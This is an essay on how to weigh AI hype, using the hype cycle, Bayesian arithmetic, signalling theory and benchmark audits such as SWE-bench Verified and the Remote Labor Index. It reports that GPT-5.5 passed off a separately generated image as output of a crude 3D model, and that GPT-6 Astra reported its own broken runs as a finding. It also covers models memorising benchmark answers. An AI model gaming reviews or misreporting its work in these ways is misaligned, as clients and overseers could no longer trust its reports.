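Gartner's hype cycle is the best-known attempt to turn such histories into a rule. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, it began in 1995, when the analyst Jackie Fenn noticed that new technologies tended to attract attention, drop out of sight and reappear a year or two later. Gartner has since drawn this pattern as a curve, with expectations on the vertical axis. After a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking, expectations rise to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", then sink into a "Trough of Disillusionment" as early customers report poor results. Those who persist learn what the technology is good for on the "Slope of Enlightenment", and the technology finally reaches a "Plateau of Productivity". Gartner calls the chart "an objective map" and says that a technology often takes three to five years to move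 through it, though some drop out before the end.

If most technologies followed Gartner's hype cycle, people could expect disappointment at the peak and recovery in the trough. Several people have checked the cycle against Gartner's own charts. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, went through two decades of them for an article that reappeared in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). In a passage that the technology critic David Gerard quotes, Mullany says he came to believe that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that people think it does because they misremember how technologies emerged.

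The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle of excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many others spread without going through this cycle. Of the technologies that fall into the trough of despondency, six in ten never recover. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, and the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover, then about half of all the technologies entered the trough and about 30 per cent of the total never left it.

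Few academic studies have examined the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies, though they thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying in other ways. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that writers on the cycle have never settled whether its vertical axis measures expectations or only visibility. They also describe research that supports a weaker version of the idea, in which two researchers analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they followed. Waves of excitement and disappointment clearly happen, but the evidence is against the claim that they form a standard sequence ending in recovery.

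The charts also can't be used to calculate a base rate. That would need a complete list of technologies and a record of what happened to each, but Gartner picks the ones that are attracting attention and drops some from later editions without explanation. Gerard notes that smartphones appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. Brown and Michael point out that accounts of this general kind are circular, because people judge how far a technology has developed by how excited everyone is about it, then use its stage of development to explain the excitement.

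Informed people disagree about where generative AI stands on the hype cycle. Senator thought it was just approaching the peak. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* puts it in the trough that follows the peak. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, reports on researchers who checked public data and found AI's popularity still growing. Each position implies a different forecast, so a prediction based on the curve mostly reflects the forecaster's view of where AI is now.

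### What earlier victories and failures predict

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn researchers who have proved doubters wrong before that the past does not predict the future. They note that neural networks in the 1980s lacked data and computing power, which both became available later. They argue that programs that try to predict crime or job performance face a different obstacle, because much of what decides a person's future isn't in the data and faster computers won't add it.

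Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to an influential essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who argued that building human expertise into AI systems holds back progress. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and language. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these are narrow tasks, or contain many narrow tasks, with clear right answers. They contrast these with car loans, where an observer watched a team of data scientists struggle even to decide what their program should predict.

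A reader who largely agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor objected that language as a whole is much broader than chess. This seems right. If language is a broad and messy domain, the success of language models since the essay appeared is evidence that the method works more widely than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. It still doesn't show that a program can predict who will commit a crime.

Earlier failures are also weaker evidence against present systems when the obstacles differ. Expert systems failed largely because people had to write and maintain their rules, and nobody writes the rules of a language model. A critic who cites expert systems against a chatbot needs to name an obstacle that stopped those systems and would also stop the chatbot.

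Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* recalls a 1984 article by Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist who expected AI to soon replace specialists in medicine, finance and the law. Executives make almost the same prediction today. When the journalist who had edited his article asked in 1998 how it had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." He attributed the failure to the difficulty of adapting a program built for one specialised task, such as chess, to another. That reason is much weaker now, because users can switch a single model from contracts to tax returns by typing a request.

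In 2020, the same journalist took the record as grounds for a much broader doubt. He listed signs that progress had stalled in some areas, quoted Marcus's warning of a possible new AI winter, and concluded that machines would never equal human intelligence, which he called "my guess, and my hope". No AI winter had come six years later. He also complained that only 15 per cent of AI studies shared their code, which was a sound reason to distrust particular results but not a basis for predicting what the next systems would do.

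Hayes-Roth's obstacle would be a poor reason to doubt the company with the bookkeeping program, but the radiologists' experience suggests a better one. Besides keeping ledgers, bookkeepers chase missing receipts, argue with suppliers and answer to the tax office when the figures are wrong. A program could keep ledgers as well as they do without taking over half of their work by 2028.

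## How much a record of overstatement should lower belief in a new claim

The third step of the argument from hype is that a claim from a source that overstates is weak evidence. We can use probability theory to calculate how weak. Suppose a hundred companies have tried to write a program that keeps a small shop's accounts as well as a qualified bookkeeper, and 20 of the programs work. Someone who knows only this should give any one of them a 20 per cent chance of working.

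### One announcement from three kinds of company

When a company announces that its program works, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the program works divided by the chance that it does not, which here is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio depends on what sort of company is making the claim.

Suppose a program has a 20 per cent chance of working, or odds of 0.25. A careful company has a 95 per cent chance of announcing success if the program works and a 5 per cent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19, so an announcement raises the odds to 4.75 and the probability to about 83 per cent. A boastful company is just as likely to announce a real success but has a 60 per cent chance of announcing success if the program fails. Its ratio is 95/60, about 1.58, which raises the probability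 only to about 28 per cent. A company that announces success whatever happens has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 20 per cent.

The same answers come from counting, if all hundred companies behave in the same way:

| Companies' behaviour | Working programs announced (of 20) | Failed programs announced (of 80) | Share of announced programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 19 | 4 | 83% |
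| Boastful | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| Always announce success | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Hype can therefore make an announcement worthless as evidence, which leaves the listener with the base rate. Belief should fall below the base rate only if companies make the announcement more often when the program fails than when it works. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, give the example of a known liar, whose word makes the opposite more likely. But most people who hype a product are not liars in this sense, since they praise good products too.

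Hype can feel like stronger evidence than it is. A listener who thought the company was careful would have given its announcement an 83 per cent chance of being true. On learning that the company is boastful, the listener should lower that to 28 per cent. The listener has learned only that the earlier confidence had little basis, though a fall of 55 points looks like a discovery about the program.

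This weakens the fourth step of the argument, that a listener should begin from doubt. The 20 per cent is low because 80 of the hundred programs failed, not because the companies boasted. If 90 of the hundred had worked, an uninformative announcement would leave the listener's belief at 90 per cent.

### Counting the same record twice

Of the hundred companies, 80 failed, which shows how hard the job is and sets the prior. Boastful companies announced 48 of those failures as successes, so an announcement is weak evidence, and this sets the likelihood ratio. A listener can use both facts but should count each only once.

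Suppose a sceptic cuts the prior probability from 20 per cent to 10 before hearing the announcement, because these companies exaggerate, and then gives the announcement a low likelihood ratio of 1.58 for the same reason. The result is 15 per cent instead of 28. The sceptic has counted the exaggeration twice, although it is evidence only about how much weight the announcement deserves.

An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by counting an announcement twice. Of the 67 programs that boastful companies announced, 19 worked, so 28 per cent of such announcements are true. That figure already takes the announcement into account. If the enthusiast treats it as a prior and then counts the announcement as further evidence, the probability rises to 39 per cent. The success rates for past promises and tested claims also describe claims that somebody had already made. Whichever reference class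 a listener chooses, its success rate estimates the chance that the new claim is true and needs no further adjustment for the fact that somebody has made it.

### When a bare promise counts against a claim

An announcement can lower belief if it leaves out something that a successful company would have included. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the reasoning with a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the law forbids lying but not silence. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty, since a seller with one apple would have mentioned it. Sellers can foresee this, so they do best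 to print the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may hide facts but not invent them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable.

In the bookkeeping example, suppose 16 of the 20 companies with working programs publish an outside test with their announcement, three make a bare announcement and one stays silent. Among the 80 failures, two companies publish a flattering test and 46 make a bare announcement. An announcement with a test is then true in 16 cases out of 18, or 89 per cent. A bare announcement is true in three cases out of 49, or 6 per cent, well below the base rate of 20 per cent. The companies are as boastful as before, and 28 per cent of all their announcements are still true, but the listener can now use the presence of a test to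 judge which ones to believe.

This works only if a successful company would have had the measurement, could have published it easily and had no good reason to keep it private. If half of those 16 companies held back their results to protect trade secrets, 11 of 57 bare announcements (19 per cent) would be true, and a missing test would be almost no evidence against a claim. Milgrom's result also assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something, but an outsider often does not know whether a company has run a test. A forecast for 2028 is not suspicious merely because it has no measurement behind it, since no one can measure 2028 yet, but a company that makes such a forecast and won't give this year's figures may be.

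Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. If a company could report ten similar test scores but advertises only 96, 94 and 91 per cent, the reader should assume that the other seven are 91 per cent or lower.

People make this sort of inference without any theory. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, showed students James's application to study mathematics at university. Some then read a reference from his mathematics teacher that called him punctual and said he always did his best to look smart. They became less willing to admit him. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who saw James once a term and could hardly be expected to know about his mathematics. When the teacher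 had first praised James's ability, the remark about punctuality helped him slightly. On this account, silence counts against a claim when a source is more likely to be silent if the claim is false than if it is true. A software company that praises its program's friendly design but gives no error rate is in the teacher's position, because it ought to know the error rate.

### Cheap talk and statements that cost something

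Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't verify it. One of Grossman's examples is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a worker, Sally, whose employer has one demanding job and one easy one. If an able Sally would be bored by the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she would want it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. A start-up that needs money has much the same incentive to make strong claims whether or not they are true.

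Between these extremes, vague claims can still convey information when precise ones can't. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a speaker with a moderate wish to mislead will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the quality of bookkeeping programs runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each company wants buyers to think its program is exactly 0.1 better than it is, because disappointed customers would cost it money. Buyers couldn't rely on exact figures, because every company would add 0.1, buyers would subtract it, and companies would then add more.

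Two words can still be informative, though. Suppose companies below 0.3 call their programs "basic" and the rest call theirs "advanced". Buyers take the words to mean 0.15 and 0.65, the averages of the two groups. A company at 0.2 would like to pass for 0.3. "Basic" puts it 0.15 below that and "advanced" 0.35 above, so it truthfully says "basic". As the wish to exaggerate grows, the dividing line moves down, reaching zero when companies want to seem 0.25 better than they are. Every company then says "advanced", and buyers learn nothing from the word.

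Lying usually has some drawback for the speaker, such as the risk of a fine or a guilty conscience. Kartik (2008) modelled this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* and found that speakers nearly always inflate their claims, and that listeners who know this discount them and are not fooled on average. A speaker who told the truth would be at a disadvantage, because listeners would discount that too. A company's inflated statements can therefore still be informative. If a company adds ten points to every accuracy score, a buyer who knows this can recover the true figure exactly. Statements become uninformative when a company would say the same thing whatever the truth is. In Kartik's model this happens at the top of the scale, where good and excellent products attract the same highest praise, so the strongest claims are the least useful for telling products apart.

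A statement avoids these problems if it would cost much more to make when it is false. An expensive advertising campaign doesn't meet this condition by itself, because it costs the same whether or not the program works. A warranty comes closer. Grossman points out that a buyer may be unable to judge how well a car was built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a promise to pay for breakdowns can stand in for a description of quality. Similarly, a bookkeeping company could promise to pay any tax penalty its program causes, which would cost little if the program is good but could ruin the company if it is bad. Such a promise is less convincing when the company may be unable to pay, and a start-up close to bankruptcy risks less by making it.

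### How a source's reliability enters the sum

So far the listener has known how boastful the company is. Philosophers have built models for a listener who has to work this out. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two of them. In the simpler one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source either always tells the truth or answers at random. Write r for the chance that it is a truthful source, and a for the chance that a random one happens to say yes. Then

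P(claim if true) = r + (1 − r)a

P(claim if false) = (1 − r)a

With r at 90 per cent and a at 50 per cent, these come to 95 and 5 per cent, the figures for the careful company. The boastful company's figures of 95 and 60 per cent correspond to an r of 35 per cent and an a of about 92 per cent. Randomness here represents the listener's ignorance of why an unreliable source says what it says.

Hahn and colleagues note that, in the model, stronger and stronger evidence from a fully reliable source can bring a listener close to certainty, while a partly reliable source can move belief only so far. If a boastful company describes fifty flawless trials, and a failing company would be just as ready to describe them, the probability stays at 28 per cent. To test whether people reason this way, they gave 97 sixth-form students short arguments, including one that a drug was safe because either one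 experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The report appeared either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the difference was greater when the source was reliable, as the theory predicts.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a listener revises both belief in a claim and trust in its source. When the careful company announces that the bookkeeping program is a success, a listener who had given the program a 20 per cent chance raises that to 83 per cent. But this listener's trust in the company falls from 90 per cent to 78, because the announcement seemed unlikely to be true. A second listener, who had given the program an 80 per cent chance, hears the same announcement and trusts the company more, up from 90 per cent to 94. The two listeners now disagree about the company as well as the program, though neither has checked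 anything.

Trust revised in this way is easy to misuse. If the first listener judges the same announcement again with the lower trust of 78 per cent, belief in the program drops from 83 to 67 per cent. This is double counting again, because the claim's improbability has reduced belief twice. Merdes and colleagues distinguish judging a source by one's own expectations from judging it by whether its statements came true. Outcomes are a much better guide when they are available, because a sceptic who trusts a company less merely for saying unlikely things has learned nothing about it beyond what the sceptic already believed.

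### When attacking the source is a fallacy

*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the usual textbook view that a speaker's bad character, self-interest or inconsistency is irrelevant to whether the speaker is right. Many philosophers now think this view is too strict. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, defends some personal attacks because they bear on the evidence. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton considered such attacks usually fallacious but legitimate when the person's character is relevant to the issue.

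Under Bayes' rule, the company's record of boasting is relevant if its word is the only evidence that the program works, because the record then sets the likelihood ratio. If the company publishes the program and anyone can run it on a year of real receipts, the record matters much less. It can still be a reason to look for a selective test or a doctored file, but not to ignore what the test found. A mathematical proof is the extreme case, because a reader who has checked every line no longer needs to consider the author's reputation.

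The most obvious fallacy is to argue that the program does not work because the company has exaggerated before. Past exaggeration can make the company's claims worthless as evidence, but rating the program's chance of working below the base rate requires evidence about the program, or a reason to find the company's silence on some point suspicious.

### Learning from a string of missed forecasts

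When a forecaster has a record, it can replace guesses about character. Let p be the unknown chance that one of the forecaster's claims comes true, and start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging p, with each value weighted by how well it fits those misses, gives the chance that the next claim comes true:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

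Under Laplace's rule of succession, a forecaster with five misses and no successes has a one in seven chance of being right next time. After ten misses, the chance is one in twelve. It never reaches zero, which is reasonable, since no run of misses proves that a forecaster will always be wrong.

The rule assumes that forecasts are independent and have the same chance of success. That is reasonable for a company that makes separate promises about separate products. It works poorly when someone predicts the same event for "next year" every year, as Musk has with self-driving, because the event may be getting closer even as the failed predictions accumulate.

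Suppose it is certain that a technology will arrive at some point in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. The chance that it arrives in the first year is one in ten. After eight years without it, only two years are left, and the chance for the next one is a half. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that it never comes, the figures are quite different:

| Misses so far | Laplace's rule | Certain to come within ten years | Even chance that it never comes |
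|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 10% | 50% | 8% |

The estimate from Laplace's rule falls with every miss, while the other two columns rise, one steeply and the other hardly at all. A listener can't tell from the forecaster's record which column to use. Someone who says "next year" every year behaves like the company that always announces success, so the latest forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener can ignore it. The listener then has to estimate the date from the technology itself, for instance from how far a test car now drives between mistakes compared with two years ago. Treating the tenth "next year" as evidence that the technology won't arrive next year is the same error as treating a company's boasts as evidence that its program fails.

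### Acting on a small probability

How far to believe a claim and what to do about it are separate questions. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L.

Suppose a school for bookkeepers can redesign its courses for $10,000, and would lose $100,000 if a working program appeared before it had done so. The school should act at any probability above 10 per cent, so the base rate of 20 per cent is enough even if the announcement is worthless as evidence. Suppose also that the program would save a shop owner $5,000 if it works and cost $20,000 in penalties if it fails. The owner should buy it only if the probability that it works is above 80 per cent. If both put the probability at 28 per cent, it makes sense for the school to prepare and for the shop owner to keep the bookkeeper.

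This reasoning can be abused, because whoever describes the danger can also choose its size. A large enough loss would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. A listener therefore has to doubt L as much as the probability, and to count what people would give up by taking the precaution if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

Repeated precautions may also wear out the people who take them. The best-studied case is the American tornado warning. About three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows in the area warned. A warning can be wrong most of the time and still be excellent evidence. If the chance of a tornado in a given place on a given afternoon is one in 10,000, a warning that is right a quarter of the time multiplies the odds by more than 3,000, and going to the cellar takes only half an hour.

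It is less certain whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no sign that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to say they took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, the outcome that matters, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that their statistics missed. The surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour. It seems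 safest to assume that false alarms do real harm, though how much is uncertain.

Unlike people who warn about AI, weather forecasters also learn within the hour whether they were right, thousands of times a year, and can adjust how readily they issue a warning.

### Whether warnings of danger are hype

Some critics think that warnings about AI are a form of advertising. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts as true and then complains about them. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds believes the same claim about the technology's power, but treats that power as a danger. Vice's *Big Tech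 Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel as its guest, made the same complaint about predictions that AI will destroy humanity, and suggested that such predictions come from people who are selling something.

Vinsel also objects to what critics choose to study. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticised researchers who talk about harm but study fashionable technologies that hardly anyone uses yet. His criticism was fair for many inventions, but it no longer fits chatbots. In any case, it is advice about how to spend research time, and a danger can be real even if other problems deserve attention first.

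His point about borrowed claims is stronger. If a company announces that its program will replace every bookkeeper, a critic deplores this, a newspaper reports the critic and a senator quotes the newspaper, a listener has heard the claim from four sources, but the only evidence for it is the company's announcement. A critic can avoid endorsing the claim by arguing only that certain people will lose their jobs if the program does what the company says. That argument can be sound even if the company's claim is false.

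Defenders of the warnings reply that few industries advertise by saying their product might kill the customer. A company could boast of its program's power without mentioning extinction, and mentioning it invites laws that would cost the company money. Critics answer that talk of distant catastrophe makes a product sound powerful, draws attention away from present complaints and may bring rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Both accounts of the motive are plausible, and an outsider can't easily tell which is stronger. The sensible response is to give a company's warning a likelihood ratio close to 1. The warning then adds little to the case for danger and takes nothing away from it, so "they only say it to sell the product" is no evidence that AI is safe.

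Many of the warnings about AI do not depend on a company's word. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had nothing to sell, and there was no AI industry from which he could have borrowed the idea. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it too, a few weeks after leaving Google so that he could speak freely. Because he had given up his post, his signature is better evidence of sincere worry than those of the chief executives.

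Sincere people can still be wrong. Hinton was presumably just as sincere in 2016 when he told hospitals to stop training radiologists. The signatories also knew each other's work and had largely the same evidence, so their several hundred names should count for much less than several hundred independent judgements. To judge how likely the danger is, a reader has to examine the argument for it, just as anyone can check a bookkeeping program by running it.

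## Weighing company claims against measured performance

Most people who hear a company's claim about an AI system cannot test the system themselves, so they have to judge the claim from what the company and others have published. That may be one sentence in a press release or several years of accident records. How far to believe the claim depends on what kind of claim it is and how directly the published evidence bears on it.

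### From a claim to a forecast

Suppose the company with the bookkeeping program announces that it "will transform accounting for small shops". A listener can turn this into a forecast in five steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it can fail. Nobody could ever show that accounting had not been transformed. "By the end of 2028, half of the country's small shops will file accounts that no bookkeeper has corrected" can turn out to be false.
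2. Decide whether the claim concerns ability, a date, reliability or value. The restated claim is about a date and about reliable use. It could fail even if the program keeps perfect books, because shopkeepers may not trust it.
3. Find the strongest evidence on that kind of claim. Here, last year's growth in paying customers is better evidence than a high score on an accounting exam.
4. Adjust for what the evidence leaves out. Some of those customers may still pay a bookkeeper to check the results.
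5. Write down a probability and a date for checking it. People tend to remember their own forecasts as better than they were.

The claims in a single announcement often differ in how easily outsiders can check them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic gave the new models' prices and said they produced text up to 30 per cent faster than the previous versions. Any customer can check both in a few minutes. Anthropic also said the models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which an engineer could check if the company shared the designs. Its claim that the models had helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" (moves of large programs from one system to another) is harder to check. An outsider would have to know what the engineers could have managed without the models, which even Anthropic probably doesn't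 know.

### Which evidence counts for most

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company wants people to believe the claim | The company might say the same if the claim were false |
| Staged demonstration | The system did the task at least once | Nobody sees the failed attempts |
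| Developer's own benchmark | Ability on a fixed set of tasks | The company chooses the tests, the settings and what to publish |
| Outside test | The same, with fewer choices left to the company | The tasks may be tidier than real work, or the grading may be wrong |
| Trial on real work | Whether the system does the job or helps people do it | Trials are small and soon out of date |
| Use at scale | Reliability and value in ordinary conditions | The evidence comes late, and popular products can still give bad answers |

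The order holds only for evidence about the same claim. Waymo's crash record over hundreds of millions of miles is excellent evidence about its taxis in Phoenix, but an outside test on ice would be better evidence of how they would drive in Oslo. A careful test by a developer can also be better than a careless one by an outsider, and careless tests are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI had reviewed several published benchmarks, judging one sound and three flawed. It could not judge four others because it had too little information.

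### How a true score can mislead

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and for about eighteen months it was the best-known measure of how well AI models repair software. It has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each one, the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it, and writes a repair. The repair must then pass a set of automated tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the fault is gone, and others that nothing else has broken.

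In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In some, the tests accepted only one way of making the repair. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail. In others, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

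Faults like these make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes them look better. The 500 problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one description and its solution when given only the problem's catalogue number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly named the software version that had introduced the setting.

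If 82 of the 500 problems are unfair, a model that has never seen the answers can get only about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9, and the 31 suspicious successes are worth about 6 points. A score of 80 could therefore come from a model that repairs nearly everything it fairly can, or from a weaker one that has memorised some answers, so a lead of two points over a rival means very little. The audit may also explain why scores in 2025 stopped short of the 88 per cent that forecasters expected. The shortfall puzzled Epoch AI when it compared the forecasts with the results, but it doubted that flawed problems were the reason, since other analyses suggested that only 5 to 10 per cent were flawed.

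OpenAI may benefit from retiring the test because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out, leaked answers can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. But OpenAI published examples that any programmer can inspect, and its own model was among those it found had seen the answers.

OpenAI's audit was sounder than its advice to other developers, which was to use a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of that test's problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score on the test had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the problems are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the top score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests that were too lenient, so an incomplete repair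 could pass.

A score can mislead even if every problem is sound, because companies choose how to count. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI counts one of its computer-security exercises as solved if the model succeeds in any of 16 attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is

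1 − 0.8^16 = 0.97

A model that fails four times out of five can therefore score 97 per cent. This score is a reasonable measure of the danger from an attacker, who can keep trying, but it would be a very poor guide for a shopkeeper who files one set of accounts a year.

### Paying projects

Most office work, unlike software repair, has no tests that a computer can run. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work by using 240 projects that freelancers had already done for money, including architectural drawings, advertisements, music editing, data analysis and simple games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work through many steps by itself, gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a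 reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the majority say yes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or about six projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Reviewers rated nearly half of the agents' work as of poor quality and found more than a third of it incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

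The judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because almost everything deserved rejection, and two judges who rejected everything without looking would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by the summer of 2026 the best automation rate was 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The new models were also tested under better conditions, with up to 24 hours for each project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision. Some of the improvement therefore came from the equipment rather than the models, though the result is still fair because a customer would use good equipment too.

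The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI judge until its verdicts on older AI models matched people's, then had it assess work by two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, though people had accepted only 6.3 per cent, and it overrated Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. In one project that shows how this can happen, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a three-dimensional model of a bathroom and make a realistic picture from it. It built a crude model and used an image generator to make a separate, attractive picture. A judge could notice this only by opening the model in the right program and looking at it.

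In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent on this index, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, so anyone who relies on an old result will be badly wrong. On 8 November 2026, for example, a reader commenting on an Epoch AI article still gave 2.5 per cent as the best agent's score.

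The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and covers 23 of the 64 categories on the website where most of the freelancers were found. A perfect score would therefore not show that AI could replace freelancers in general. The Center for AI Safety also found that the agents were no less successful at jobs that take people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

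### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing a chart, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Epoch AI can grade this work better than anyone else. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements for an employee's work. It counts this as failing the task, because somebody at Epoch AI would have had to reject or revise the work.

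In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report might have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, again, none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

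AI had no successes partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Epoch AI now partly automates its basic chart-making, and it had removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If an organisation drops each task once a model can do it, the models will always score zero on what is left. The charts should count as a modest success for AI.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a quite different impression of the model that Epoch AI tested in October. OpenAI says the model can do research online, analyse scientific data and draw graphs. It reports a score of 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for an earlier model. All of this may be true, but the data analysis and graphs that the model produced for Epoch AI needed correction before they could be used.

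### Programmers who felt faster

Companies often quote satisfied customers, whose opinions seem more trustworthy than the company's own. A trial by the research organisation METR suggests that customers can be sincerely wrong about how much a product helps them (Becker and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

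Programmers in a METR study expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. METR recorded the times and found that tasks on which they could use AI took 19 per cent longer, with a range of uncertainty from 2 to 39 per cent.

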